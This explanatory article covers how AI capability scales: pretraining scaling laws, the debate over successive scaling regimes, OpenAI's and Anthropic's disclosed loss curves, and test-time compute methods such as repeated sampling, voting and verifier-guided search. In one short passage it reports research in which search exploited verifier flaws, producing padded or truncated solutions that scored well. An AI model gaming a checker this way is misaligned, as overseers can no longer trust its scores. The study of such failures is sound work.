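# Scaling AI after pretraining: test-time compute, self-play and persistent memory

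## What is being scaled, and how does a language model learn?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes which words are likely to follow, and by repeating that step it can write an essay, answer a question or produce working software. Until about 2024, developers improved these models mostly by *pretraining* larger ones on more text with more computing power ("compute"). The gains were regular enough that developers could forecast them before paying for a training run. Since then, developers have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and is trained to favour the attempts that score well, and on *test-time compute*, the computing a model uses while it works on a problem.

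Many researchers see this as a succession of scaling regimes, each taking over as the previous one yields smaller gains. Some expect the next regime to come from self-play, where a model trains against opponents or problems of its own making, and others expect it to come from memory that lasts beyond a single task. This view is disputed, partly because Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

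### Tokens, weights and the training step

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are often whole short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its text collection contained 16.2 billion words, which the tokenizer split into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

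The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers inside the model that determine how it turns the tokens so far into a prediction. A large model has billions of them. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

In each training step, the model takes a batch of text and, for each position in it, computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, using only the tokens before that position. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and computes a single number, the loss, that measures the mismatch. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers it. Pretraining can use so much text because the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. *Training Compute-Optimal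 Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports batches of 1.5 million tokens, later 3 million, for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. With batches of that size, training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly half a million to a million steps.

The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in nats. Suppose a model is predicting the last word of "she put the kettle on the stove". If it gave "stove" a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. At one in ten the loss is 2.30, and at one in a hundred it is 4.61. The average loss over a large body of text not used in training is the *log-perplexity*, also known as cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Raising *e* to the log-perplexity gives the perplexity. At a perplexity of 7, the average prediction is as uncertain as a choice among seven equally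 likely tokens. Two values are comparable only if they come from the same text and the same tokenizer, so OpenAI's recent figures, measured on the company's own codebase, are not comparable with figures for web text.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post that argues for log-perplexity as a shared yardstick, concedes that it "does not directly correspond to a task we care about". The case for using it is that a wide range of abilities has appeared as it fell. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. This makes some sense, since predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry. But OpenAI says it was not clear beforehand which ability would appear at which level of loss, and a law that forecasts the loss does not predict this.

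### The pretraining scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss fell along power laws. Doubling the number of weights multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size, as long as there was enough training data. Some of their trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. They concluded from the curves that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. By early 2022 there were several models with between 175 and 530 billion weights, all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

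Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and concluded that this was the wrong balance. They found that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so that with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The researchers acknowledged that this pair was their only comparison at large scale.

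*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how they counted weights. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the weights that convert tokens into numbers, which are a large share of the total in small models. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the earlier team's learning-rate schedule, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and the small size of its models. The 2024 paper confirms that model size mattered, but in its experiments changing the counting method reproduced the disagreement and changing the schedule did not.

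The law that came out of the 2022 work has this form:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the log-perplexity that the finished model should reach.
- $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ the number of tokens in training.
- $E$ is the floor, the error that would remain for an ideal predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- $A$ and $\alpha$ describe the penalty for having a finite model: $A$ sets its size and $\alpha$ how fast it shrinks as $N$ grows.
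- $B$ and $\beta$ do the same for finite training data.

Training compute, $C$, is about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, or six per weight for each training token. Running the model forward takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments to the weights takes about four.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla's 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens they give

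$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937$$

at a cost of about $5.9\times10^{23}$ operations. Now keep the model the same size and double the data, then double it again.

| Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
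| 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 | |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.0835 | 0.1344 | 1.908 | 0.029 |
| 5.6 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.0835 | 0.1107 | 1.884 | 0.024 |

The first doubling of the data lowers the perplexity from about 6.9 to 6.7. The second requires twice as much additional text as the first and lowers it by less. Halving the data penalty takes roughly twelve times the data, and even unlimited text would leave this model at a loss of about 1.77, because the size penalty doesn't change.

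Diminishing returns in loss may not mean diminishing returns in usefulness. OpenAI expects that when loss is close to its floor, smaller gains in perplexity will bring larger jumps in ability. This is still an expectation rather than a measurement, but it means that nobody can read the value of a training run directly from the last column.

The published constants turned out to be unreliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the same formula again. The new fit gave a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69 and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team later confirmed, and rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. With the new constants, the first doubling in the table lowers the loss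 by about 0.017 instead of 0.029. They also imply that the best use of compute is about 20 tokens per weight, which matches how Chinchilla was trained, whereas the published constants implied about 70. The new constants are still uncertain (the standard error on the new $B$ is more than half of $B$), so it seems safest to trust the shape of the curve more than its exact values.

Developers have since deliberately moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio. Meta's Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at over ten times the Chinchilla amount. The ratio minimises only the compute used for training, but a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative formula that had lower errors than Chinchilla's on a collection of training runs named Farseer, both inside and beyond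 the fitted range. Still, *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Chinchilla fitting method as widely used.

### What counts as a scaling regime

A *scaling regime* is a period or method in which adding one resource yields fairly predictable gains over several orders of magnitude. Many writers say "paradigm" for the same thing. The definition comes down to three tests:

1. There is a resource that a developer can keep increasing.
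2. Someone has measured the gain, and it follows a curve over orders of magnitude.
3. A limit sets in, either because the curve flattens or because the resource runs short.

Many real improvements fail the first test. Hoffmann and colleagues improved the loss by replacing Adam, a standard rule for adjusting the weights, with a variant named AdamW, but a developer can make that switch only once. Two good results at neighbouring scales fail the second test, because almost any kind of curve can be fitted through two points.

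Pretraining easily passes the first two tests, but the third is harder to apply. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their trends and could only reason that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. The later formula gives a value for the floor, the lowest loss that scaling can reach. But the two estimates of it differ by 0.13, several times the improvement from doubling the data, and OpenAI writes that it does not know the floor for its own test data. The supply of training data may limit scaling before the floor does. By the 2022 projections, a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion weights would need about 216 trillion tokens, roughly fourteen times as many as Llama 3 70B reportedly used.

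Gains are expected to slow along the curve, so a slowdown doesn't prove that pretraining has hit a limit. Showing that it has would take a measured departure from the curve, or evidence that developers can no longer get the text or compute to move along it.

### Reinforcement learning, and where a model holds information

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but is not yet good at following instructions. Developers then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a *verifier*, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker, marks each one. The training software then adjusts the weights to make whatever the successful attempts contained more probable. Ordinary text provides a right answer at every token, while a verifier may give a single verdict on an attempt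 thousands of tokens long, so the model gets much less feedback per unit of computing. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes both stages for one model. Scaling measurements guided the choices in pretraining, and a long run of reinforcement learning followed, with "log-linear" gains, meaning about the same improvement each time the training effort grows by the same factor. Log-perplexity is a poor measure of progress in this second stage. OpenAI points out that step-by-step reasoning drastically improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

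In ordinary use, the weights no longer change. The model computes each new token from the text in its *context window*, the tokens it can attend to at one time. The window holds the user's question, any documents that came with it and the answer so far. The model adds each new token to the window and repeats the computation, reusing stored intermediate values (the KV cache) instead of reprocessing the earlier tokens. The models of Kaplan and colleagues had a window of 1,024 tokens, or about 700 words. Later models have far longer windows, but text outside the window still has no direct effect on the next token.

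A model can hold information in its context, in external memory or in its weights. If someone pastes a lease into a chat and asks how much notice the landlord must give, the pasted text is in the context, and the model answers from it. *External memory* means notes, files or databases outside the model. A coding assistant might write in a file that a project's tests take ten minutes to run, and read the file again the next morning. It reads and writes through the *harness*, the software around the model that manages its tools, context and notes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. When a user asks for the capital of France, with no document attached and no file to search, the answer "Paris" comes from the weights. Adding something new to the weights takes further training, which can damage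 what they already held, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

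## Has progress moved from one scaling regime to the next?

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1's mathematics scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time on each problem. Developers could now scale both, just as many were wondering how much more they could get out of pretraining. Over the next few months the idea took hold that the field was moving from one scaling regime to another.

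### The case for succession

The best-known advocate of this idea is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024. In a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining in its familiar form would end because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He compared the internet's text to a fossil fuel, a stock that developers are using up. He named agents, synthetic data and test-time compute as possible successors.

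Others pointed to cost, because under the scaling law each further drop in loss costs more than the one before, and a larger model also needs more computing every time someone uses it. In late 2024 several news outlets reported that the newest large training runs had improved on their predecessors by less than the developers had hoped. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far, disappointed many users. These results would be evidence that the scaling law had broken down only if loss had fallen less than the law predicted. The news reports rarely made clear whether that had happened, or whether loss had fallen as predicted but the models were less useful than people expected.

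Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was newer and more capable. If so, OpenAI made its main advance of 2025 without a larger training run.

In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, popularised a related account with three scaling laws, one for pretraining, one for the training that follows it, and one for test-time compute. In his account the newer laws apply alongside the first, and all three increase the demand for computing, though people often cite it as a version of the succession argument. Nvidia sells the chips, so he had an interest in concluding that demand would increase.

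Sutskever has since divided the field's history into broader periods. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers", because the scale is already so big. His claim is about whether the next large gains will come from new ideas or from more scaling, so it could be true even if text didn't run out and pretraining kept improving.

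### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Outsiders had little direct evidence on any of this until 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, published OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post charts the log-perplexity of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased internal model. The test data is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki says he chose code because OpenAI relies most on its code results to judge its pretraining.

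GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The latest models are below 0.8, and Pachocki puts one of them at about 0.76.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads these values as natural logarithms. On that reading, perplexity fell from about 2.69 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.14 for the 0.76 model, and the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. This four-year gain applies at every token, and a program of a few hundred lines contains thousands of them, so it matters more than the percentages may suggest.

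Most of the fall in loss came at the two ends of the period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law study and now chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, went through the same series in a reply to Pachocki. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures, which put GPT-4o and o1 at about 0.904 and o3 at 0.902. GPT-4.5 was the exception at 0.876, but OpenAI's next models went back to roughly the GPT-4 level, and the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

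GPT-4.5 was the only much larger base model OpenAI released in those years. It disappointed users, but its loss did fall. The flat stretch around it therefore looks more like a period when OpenAI put its effort elsewhere than one when pretraining had stopped working.

### How much faster is the loss falling, and why?

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, all at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the series, joined at a breakpoint in February 2026. They left out the unreleased internal model. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it. Going from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the first rate and about eleven months at the second.

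The ratio of seven depends partly on how one draws the lines. The earlier line averages a drop of about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a long stretch of almost no change. The later line starts from the GPT-5 models, whose loss was higher than GPT-4.5's a year earlier. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 fall only regained a level that OpenAI had already reached. From GPT-4.5 to the 0.76 model, the best loss fell by 0.116 in at most 21 months, or around 0.07 a year, which is about three times the earlier rate. That is still a clear acceleration, but the steep line rests on a few models released within a single year.

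Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI automating parts of the work. He says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests a possible explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and produced a model codenamed Spud around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply, in quick succession, the research and computing power it had accumulated. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises the METR analysis for leaving it out.

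This seems to be the simplest explanation, since it accounts for both the flat stretch and the steep fall without assuming a new law of progress. If it is right, the steep rate probably won't last, because a company can only catch up once. A continued fall at the same pace through 2027 would count against it. Such a fall would show up quickly, since at METR's later rate a model at 0.76 would be followed by one at 0.70 in less than five months.

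OpenAI's chart plots its models' losses against dates and doesn't show how much compute each model took. The succession argument depends on that information, because a scaling regime relates a gain to a resource. Raschka, who takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued, says he would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 2026 models moved further along the old curve or whether better methods and data shifted the curve.

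There is some evidence for the second possibility. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public training recipe and each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. Still, the result weakens the argument from limited text, because developers who run short of new text can gain a good deal by better choosing and cleaning the text they have.

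Anthropic's disclosures also fit this picture. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is no more than about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. McCandlish said people tend to overestimate how much compute the models took. He did not give the compute of the company's earlier models, so his statement can't show how much of the progress came from efficiency.

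### Could the shape of the curve be an artefact?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about the economics of AI scaling, suspects that it is. Mowshowitz, who passes on the objection, doubts it but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. The size of the test set is probably not the main problem, because all the models predict the same text, so an unusually easy or difficult sample shifts all their scores in the same direction. A small sample does make it less certain that the trend would hold for other code, and even less certain that it would hold for other kinds of text.

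A change of tokenizer could distort the series more. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series may not correct for it. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how much text each token covers. Suppose the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have the same total error spread over fewer tokens, and its score would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. A score of 0.904 would therefore be a real improvement of about 0.05. If something like this happened, pretraining made more progress between 2023 and 2025 than the chart shows, and the 2026 acceleration is less abrupt. But the switch cannot explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterwards.

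The mixture of training data could explain part of that fall. Adding more code to the training text usually lowers the loss on code by more than the loss on other material. Patel and Han decided against comparing their models by loss on a fixed dataset for this reason, since each was trained on different text. Pachocki accepts the point for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and says their ability to predict code is a poor proxy for their general capabilities. He does not say how much OpenAI changed the share of code after GPT-3.5. He also notes that the metric is hard to compare between developers who use different test sets and training mixtures.

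The best evidence that the recent fall is real comes from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. According to 机器之心, the curve's last points are three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a sharply lower loss than its predecessors, and its capability score is well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A quirk of OpenAI's codebase or tokenizer would not lower another company's loss. Both companies may have shifted their training towards code at about the same time, but that would not so easily explain the higher capability score.

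### Replacement, addition or elicitation

If each regime replaced the last, pretraining should have stopped contributing once reasoning models arrived. The years from 2023 to 2025 fit this fairly well, since OpenAI's base models hardly improved while its products improved a great deal. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

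Then the loss fell again in 2026, which the replacement reading did not predict. Its defenders could say that Sutskever only announced the end of pretraining in its familiar form. His later division of AI progress into periods holds up better than his earlier warning. If the gains of 2026 came from two years of accumulated research, applied on very large computers, they fit his new age of research well. But they contradict the stronger claim that pretraining could yield no more substantial gains. Succession seems to describe well where developers found the cheapest gains at a given time, but not which methods were exhausted.

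Kaplan's comparison of losses with capability scores makes it possible to look at the contributions separately. The scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks by the count in Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
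| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, OpenAI improved the base model and the score rose by 10 points. From GPT-4o to o1, it kept the loss the same but added reasoning, and the score rose by 15.5 points. This is not a controlled comparison, since OpenAI also changed other parts of the later training between these models, but the two gains are hard to reconcile with the view that only one regime is productive at a time.

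The timing of the broader acceleration supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time, as Todd remarks, that people were saying pretraining had hit a wall. Epoch links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but the timing matches only roughly, because the estimated break comes five months before o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that several things changed within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing at answer time, so the data cannot isolate one cause. Progress sped up on three of the four measures in that analysis. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, it continued along a single linear trend. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent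 reinforcement learning has not focused on. This suggests that the new gains were concentrated on the kinds of task that developers trained for.

Different companies also sped up at different times. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments begun that year, attributes the 2024 acceleration almost entirely to OpenAI. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Some observers credit this later change to coding agents that speed up AI research. nostalgebraist suggests it may simply reflect large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic, since each company has doubled its pace once and the frontier as a whole has not doubled its pace twice.

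If so, reinforcement learning adds a boost to a longer trend. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes a similar case for METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. Spending on reinforcement learning started far below spending on pretraining, so developers could multiply it quickly without greatly increasing the total bill. Once the two are about equal, they can no longer do this. The post estimates that the catch-up would give the long-run trend a one-time shift forward of less than a year.

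Pachocki holds that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning mostly elicit what is already there. He concedes that progress in algorithms can blur the distinction between the stages. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

This would explain why reasoning models appeared when they did. Pachocki says that GPT-4 could already use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, and that this observation led OpenAI to train for it deliberately. On his account, OpenAI spent the flat stretch drawing out abilities that its base models had possessed since 2023. His most striking evidence is that OpenAI had been giving open math problems to its models for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to appear when it moved to a model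 with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. But that model presumably had newer reinforcement learning as well as a better base, so the episode does not show which mattered more.

It is hard to say what would count against this view. A gain of 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, whose base models have almost the same loss, is a lot to attribute to drawing out latent ability. If any ability that appears after reinforcement learning counts as having been latent, the claim is true by definition. It becomes testable if it implies that later training brings diminishing gains on a given base and that a better base raises the limit. If the gains simply add, the steps from GPT-4o to o3 would also have been worth about 22 points on GPT-4.5's base, for a score of around 159. On Pachocki's view, one would expect a higher score, since a stronger base would have more to draw out.

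The published scores don't yet settle whether the gains are shrinking. OpenAI's first step brought 15.5 points, and its second, from o1 to o3, brought 6.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical pretraining losses, scored 130, 133 and 140, so the second step was larger than the first. Whether the return on training is falling also depends on how much training went into each step. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it said it had used an order of magnitude more compute for reinforcement learning than it had for o1, but calculating the trend would require the same figure for the other steps.

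## What does more computing at answer time buy, and at what cost?

Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 outperform GPT-4o partly because they use more computing to answer each question. This expense comes on top of the training budget and recurs with every question. Whether it is worth the money depends on how often the model succeeds in a single attempt and whether anyone can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

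### Many attempts or longer ones

*Parallel* methods, one of the two basic ways to use test-time compute, have the model make many separate attempts at the same problem. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A selection rule then picks one. A majority vote takes the most common final answer, while best-of-N takes the attempt that scores highest with a verifier. The verifier is often a reward model, a second model trained to judge answers.

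In *sequential* methods, each step builds on the text before it. The model reasons at greater length, or rereads and revises its answer. Tree search mixes the two approaches. The model proposes several next steps, a verifier scores them, and the model continues only from the best.

A hundred attempts can run in parallel on separate chips, so the user waits about as long as for one. A chain of reasoning a hundred times as long takes at least a hundred times as long to write, because each token depends on the ones before it. But in a single chain the model can correct its earlier mistakes, which separate attempts cannot do for each other.

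### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.98^{100}$, or about 0.13. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is therefore about 87%. Reaching 50% coverage takes 35 attempts, and reaching 99% takes 228.

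When *p* is small, coverage is close to $1-e^{-kp}$, which depends only on the product of *k* and *p*. Doubling the success rate of a single attempt then raises coverage about as much as doubling the number of attempts. Better training therefore makes test-time compute more effective, which is another reason to doubt that one regime simply replaces the other. If *p* is zero, coverage stays at zero regardless of the number of attempts.

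Real problems differ in difficulty, which greatly slows the gains from repeated attempts. For example, a model could average a 2% success rate per attempt on two different sets of 100 problems. In the first set, it has a 2% chance of solving each problem. In the second, it has a 19% chance on each of ten problems and about a 0.11% chance on each of the other ninety.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage, equal difficulty | Coverage, unequal difficulty |
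|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 19% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 70% |

In the second set, the model soon solves the ten easy problems, and further attempts on them are wasted. Putting the average *p* into the formula therefore overstates coverage whenever difficulty varies. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* has a small real example from a test of very hard mathematics. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs. With equal chances, the two runs together should have solved about 11 different problems, but they solved 8. (The runs used different software set-ups, so they weren't exact repeats.)

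Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem on four of them. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive-programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. With the same harness, five attempts by the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

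On most tasks, the results roughly followed the curve

$$\log(\text{coverage}) \approx a\,k^{b}$$

with *a* and *b* both negative, so that each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the logarithm of coverage by the same factor. Repeated sampling thus comes close to being a scaling regime in its own right, with a measured curve over four orders of magnitude. The fit is looser than for pretraining, though, and one of the Llama 3 models departed from it clearly on formal proofs. There were also outright failures. Pythia, a family of older open models, solved none of the competitive-programming problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because its training text contained less code.

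### Picking the right attempt

Coverage measures only whether at least one attempt is correct. In the example with a 2% success rate, 100 attempts contain two correct answers on average. Someone who picks one attempt at random will be right 2% of the time, the same as if the model had tried once.

A majority vote helps only when the correct answer is also the most common one. If the model gives the correct answer 2% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more certain to win. A proof checker removes this problem because it can identify a correct proof even if the model rarely produces one.

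An imperfect verifier also limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If about two of 100 attempts are correct, it would accept those two and about five wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 29% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, it would accept about a hundred times as many of each, so the proportion would stay the same.

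This is roughly what Brown and colleagues saw on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 attempts, the model produced at least one correct answer to nearly every problem, but the selection methods picked a correct answer for fewer than half of them.

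Coverage on these problems counts only the final answer, so many of the rare correct answers could have been lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues checked 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers on GSM8K, an easier set of word problems, and judged over 90% of them sound. A better verifier would therefore have had sound reasoning to detect. However, they checked only one model, and guessing may matter more for weaker ones. Coverage on MATH for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, and some of those correct answers probably came from invalid reasoning.

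Software tests are better than votes but also fallible. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail the same solution on another. In the competitive-programming set, 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions had tests that rejected a solution listed as correct. A model that makes many attempts can benefit from the first kind of error, because only one attempt has to pass.

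### When more search or revision does harm

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) directly compared parallel and sequential methods in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They tested one of Google's PaLM 2 models on 500 MATH questions, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. They trained a verifier to score each step of a solution for search, and they trained the model to revise its answers using sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one.

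Revision alone worked best on easy questions, where the first attempt is usually on the right track and needs only small corrections. A mixture of revision and fresh attempts worked best on harder questions, presumably because the model had to try different approaches before it had anything worth revising. By choosing the best method for each difficulty level, the researchers matched or nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computing, for instance 64 attempts instead of 256. They didn't count the computing used to estimate each question's difficulty, which took those 2,048 attempts, so the practical saving would be smaller unless someone can estimate difficulty with little computing.

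The same experiments contain several cases where extra computing achieved nothing or made matters worse:

- On the two easiest levels, a step-by-step search (beam search) became less accurate as its budget grew. The search was finding solutions that exploited errors in the verifier, such as ones padded with repetitive steps or cut down to one or two steps.
- Lookahead search, which simulates several steps ahead before choosing one, generally did worst for its cost, although it was the most powerful method.
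- The revision model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so it still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among its versions.
- On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

These models are old, and training for long reasoning has since made revision much more reliable. The reason search failed on easy questions still applies, because it depends on the verifier rather than the model. When the verifier's scores are flawed, searching harder for a high score exploits more of those flaws.

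Snell and colleagues also asked whether test-time compute can stand in for pretraining. They compared their model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once, and gave both the same total computing for training and use. How much the smaller model can spend on each answer then depends on how heavily people will use it. Let $X$ be its training compute and $Y$ the compute for all its answers at one attempt each. The larger model costs $14(X+Y)$ in total. If the smaller one may spend as much, each of its answers can use

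$$14 + 13\,\frac{X}{Y}$$

times as much computing as a single attempt. If $Y$ is a tenth of $X$, that is 144 times as much. If $Y$ is ten times $X$, it is only about 15 times. In the experiments, the smaller model often won in the first kind of case. With heavy use it kept its advantage on easy questions, but the larger model did better on hard ones.

Later work reported that extra computing at answer time could make up for even larger gaps in model size. According to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion weights outperformed one with 405 billion on MATH questions, and a 7-billion model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1, after the researchers fitted the method to each model, verifier and level of difficulty. School and competition mathematics suits this approach because a small model already has most of the knowledge it needs. Extra attempts would help much less if the model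 had never encountered the relevant facts.

### Choosing the model size and the number of attempts together

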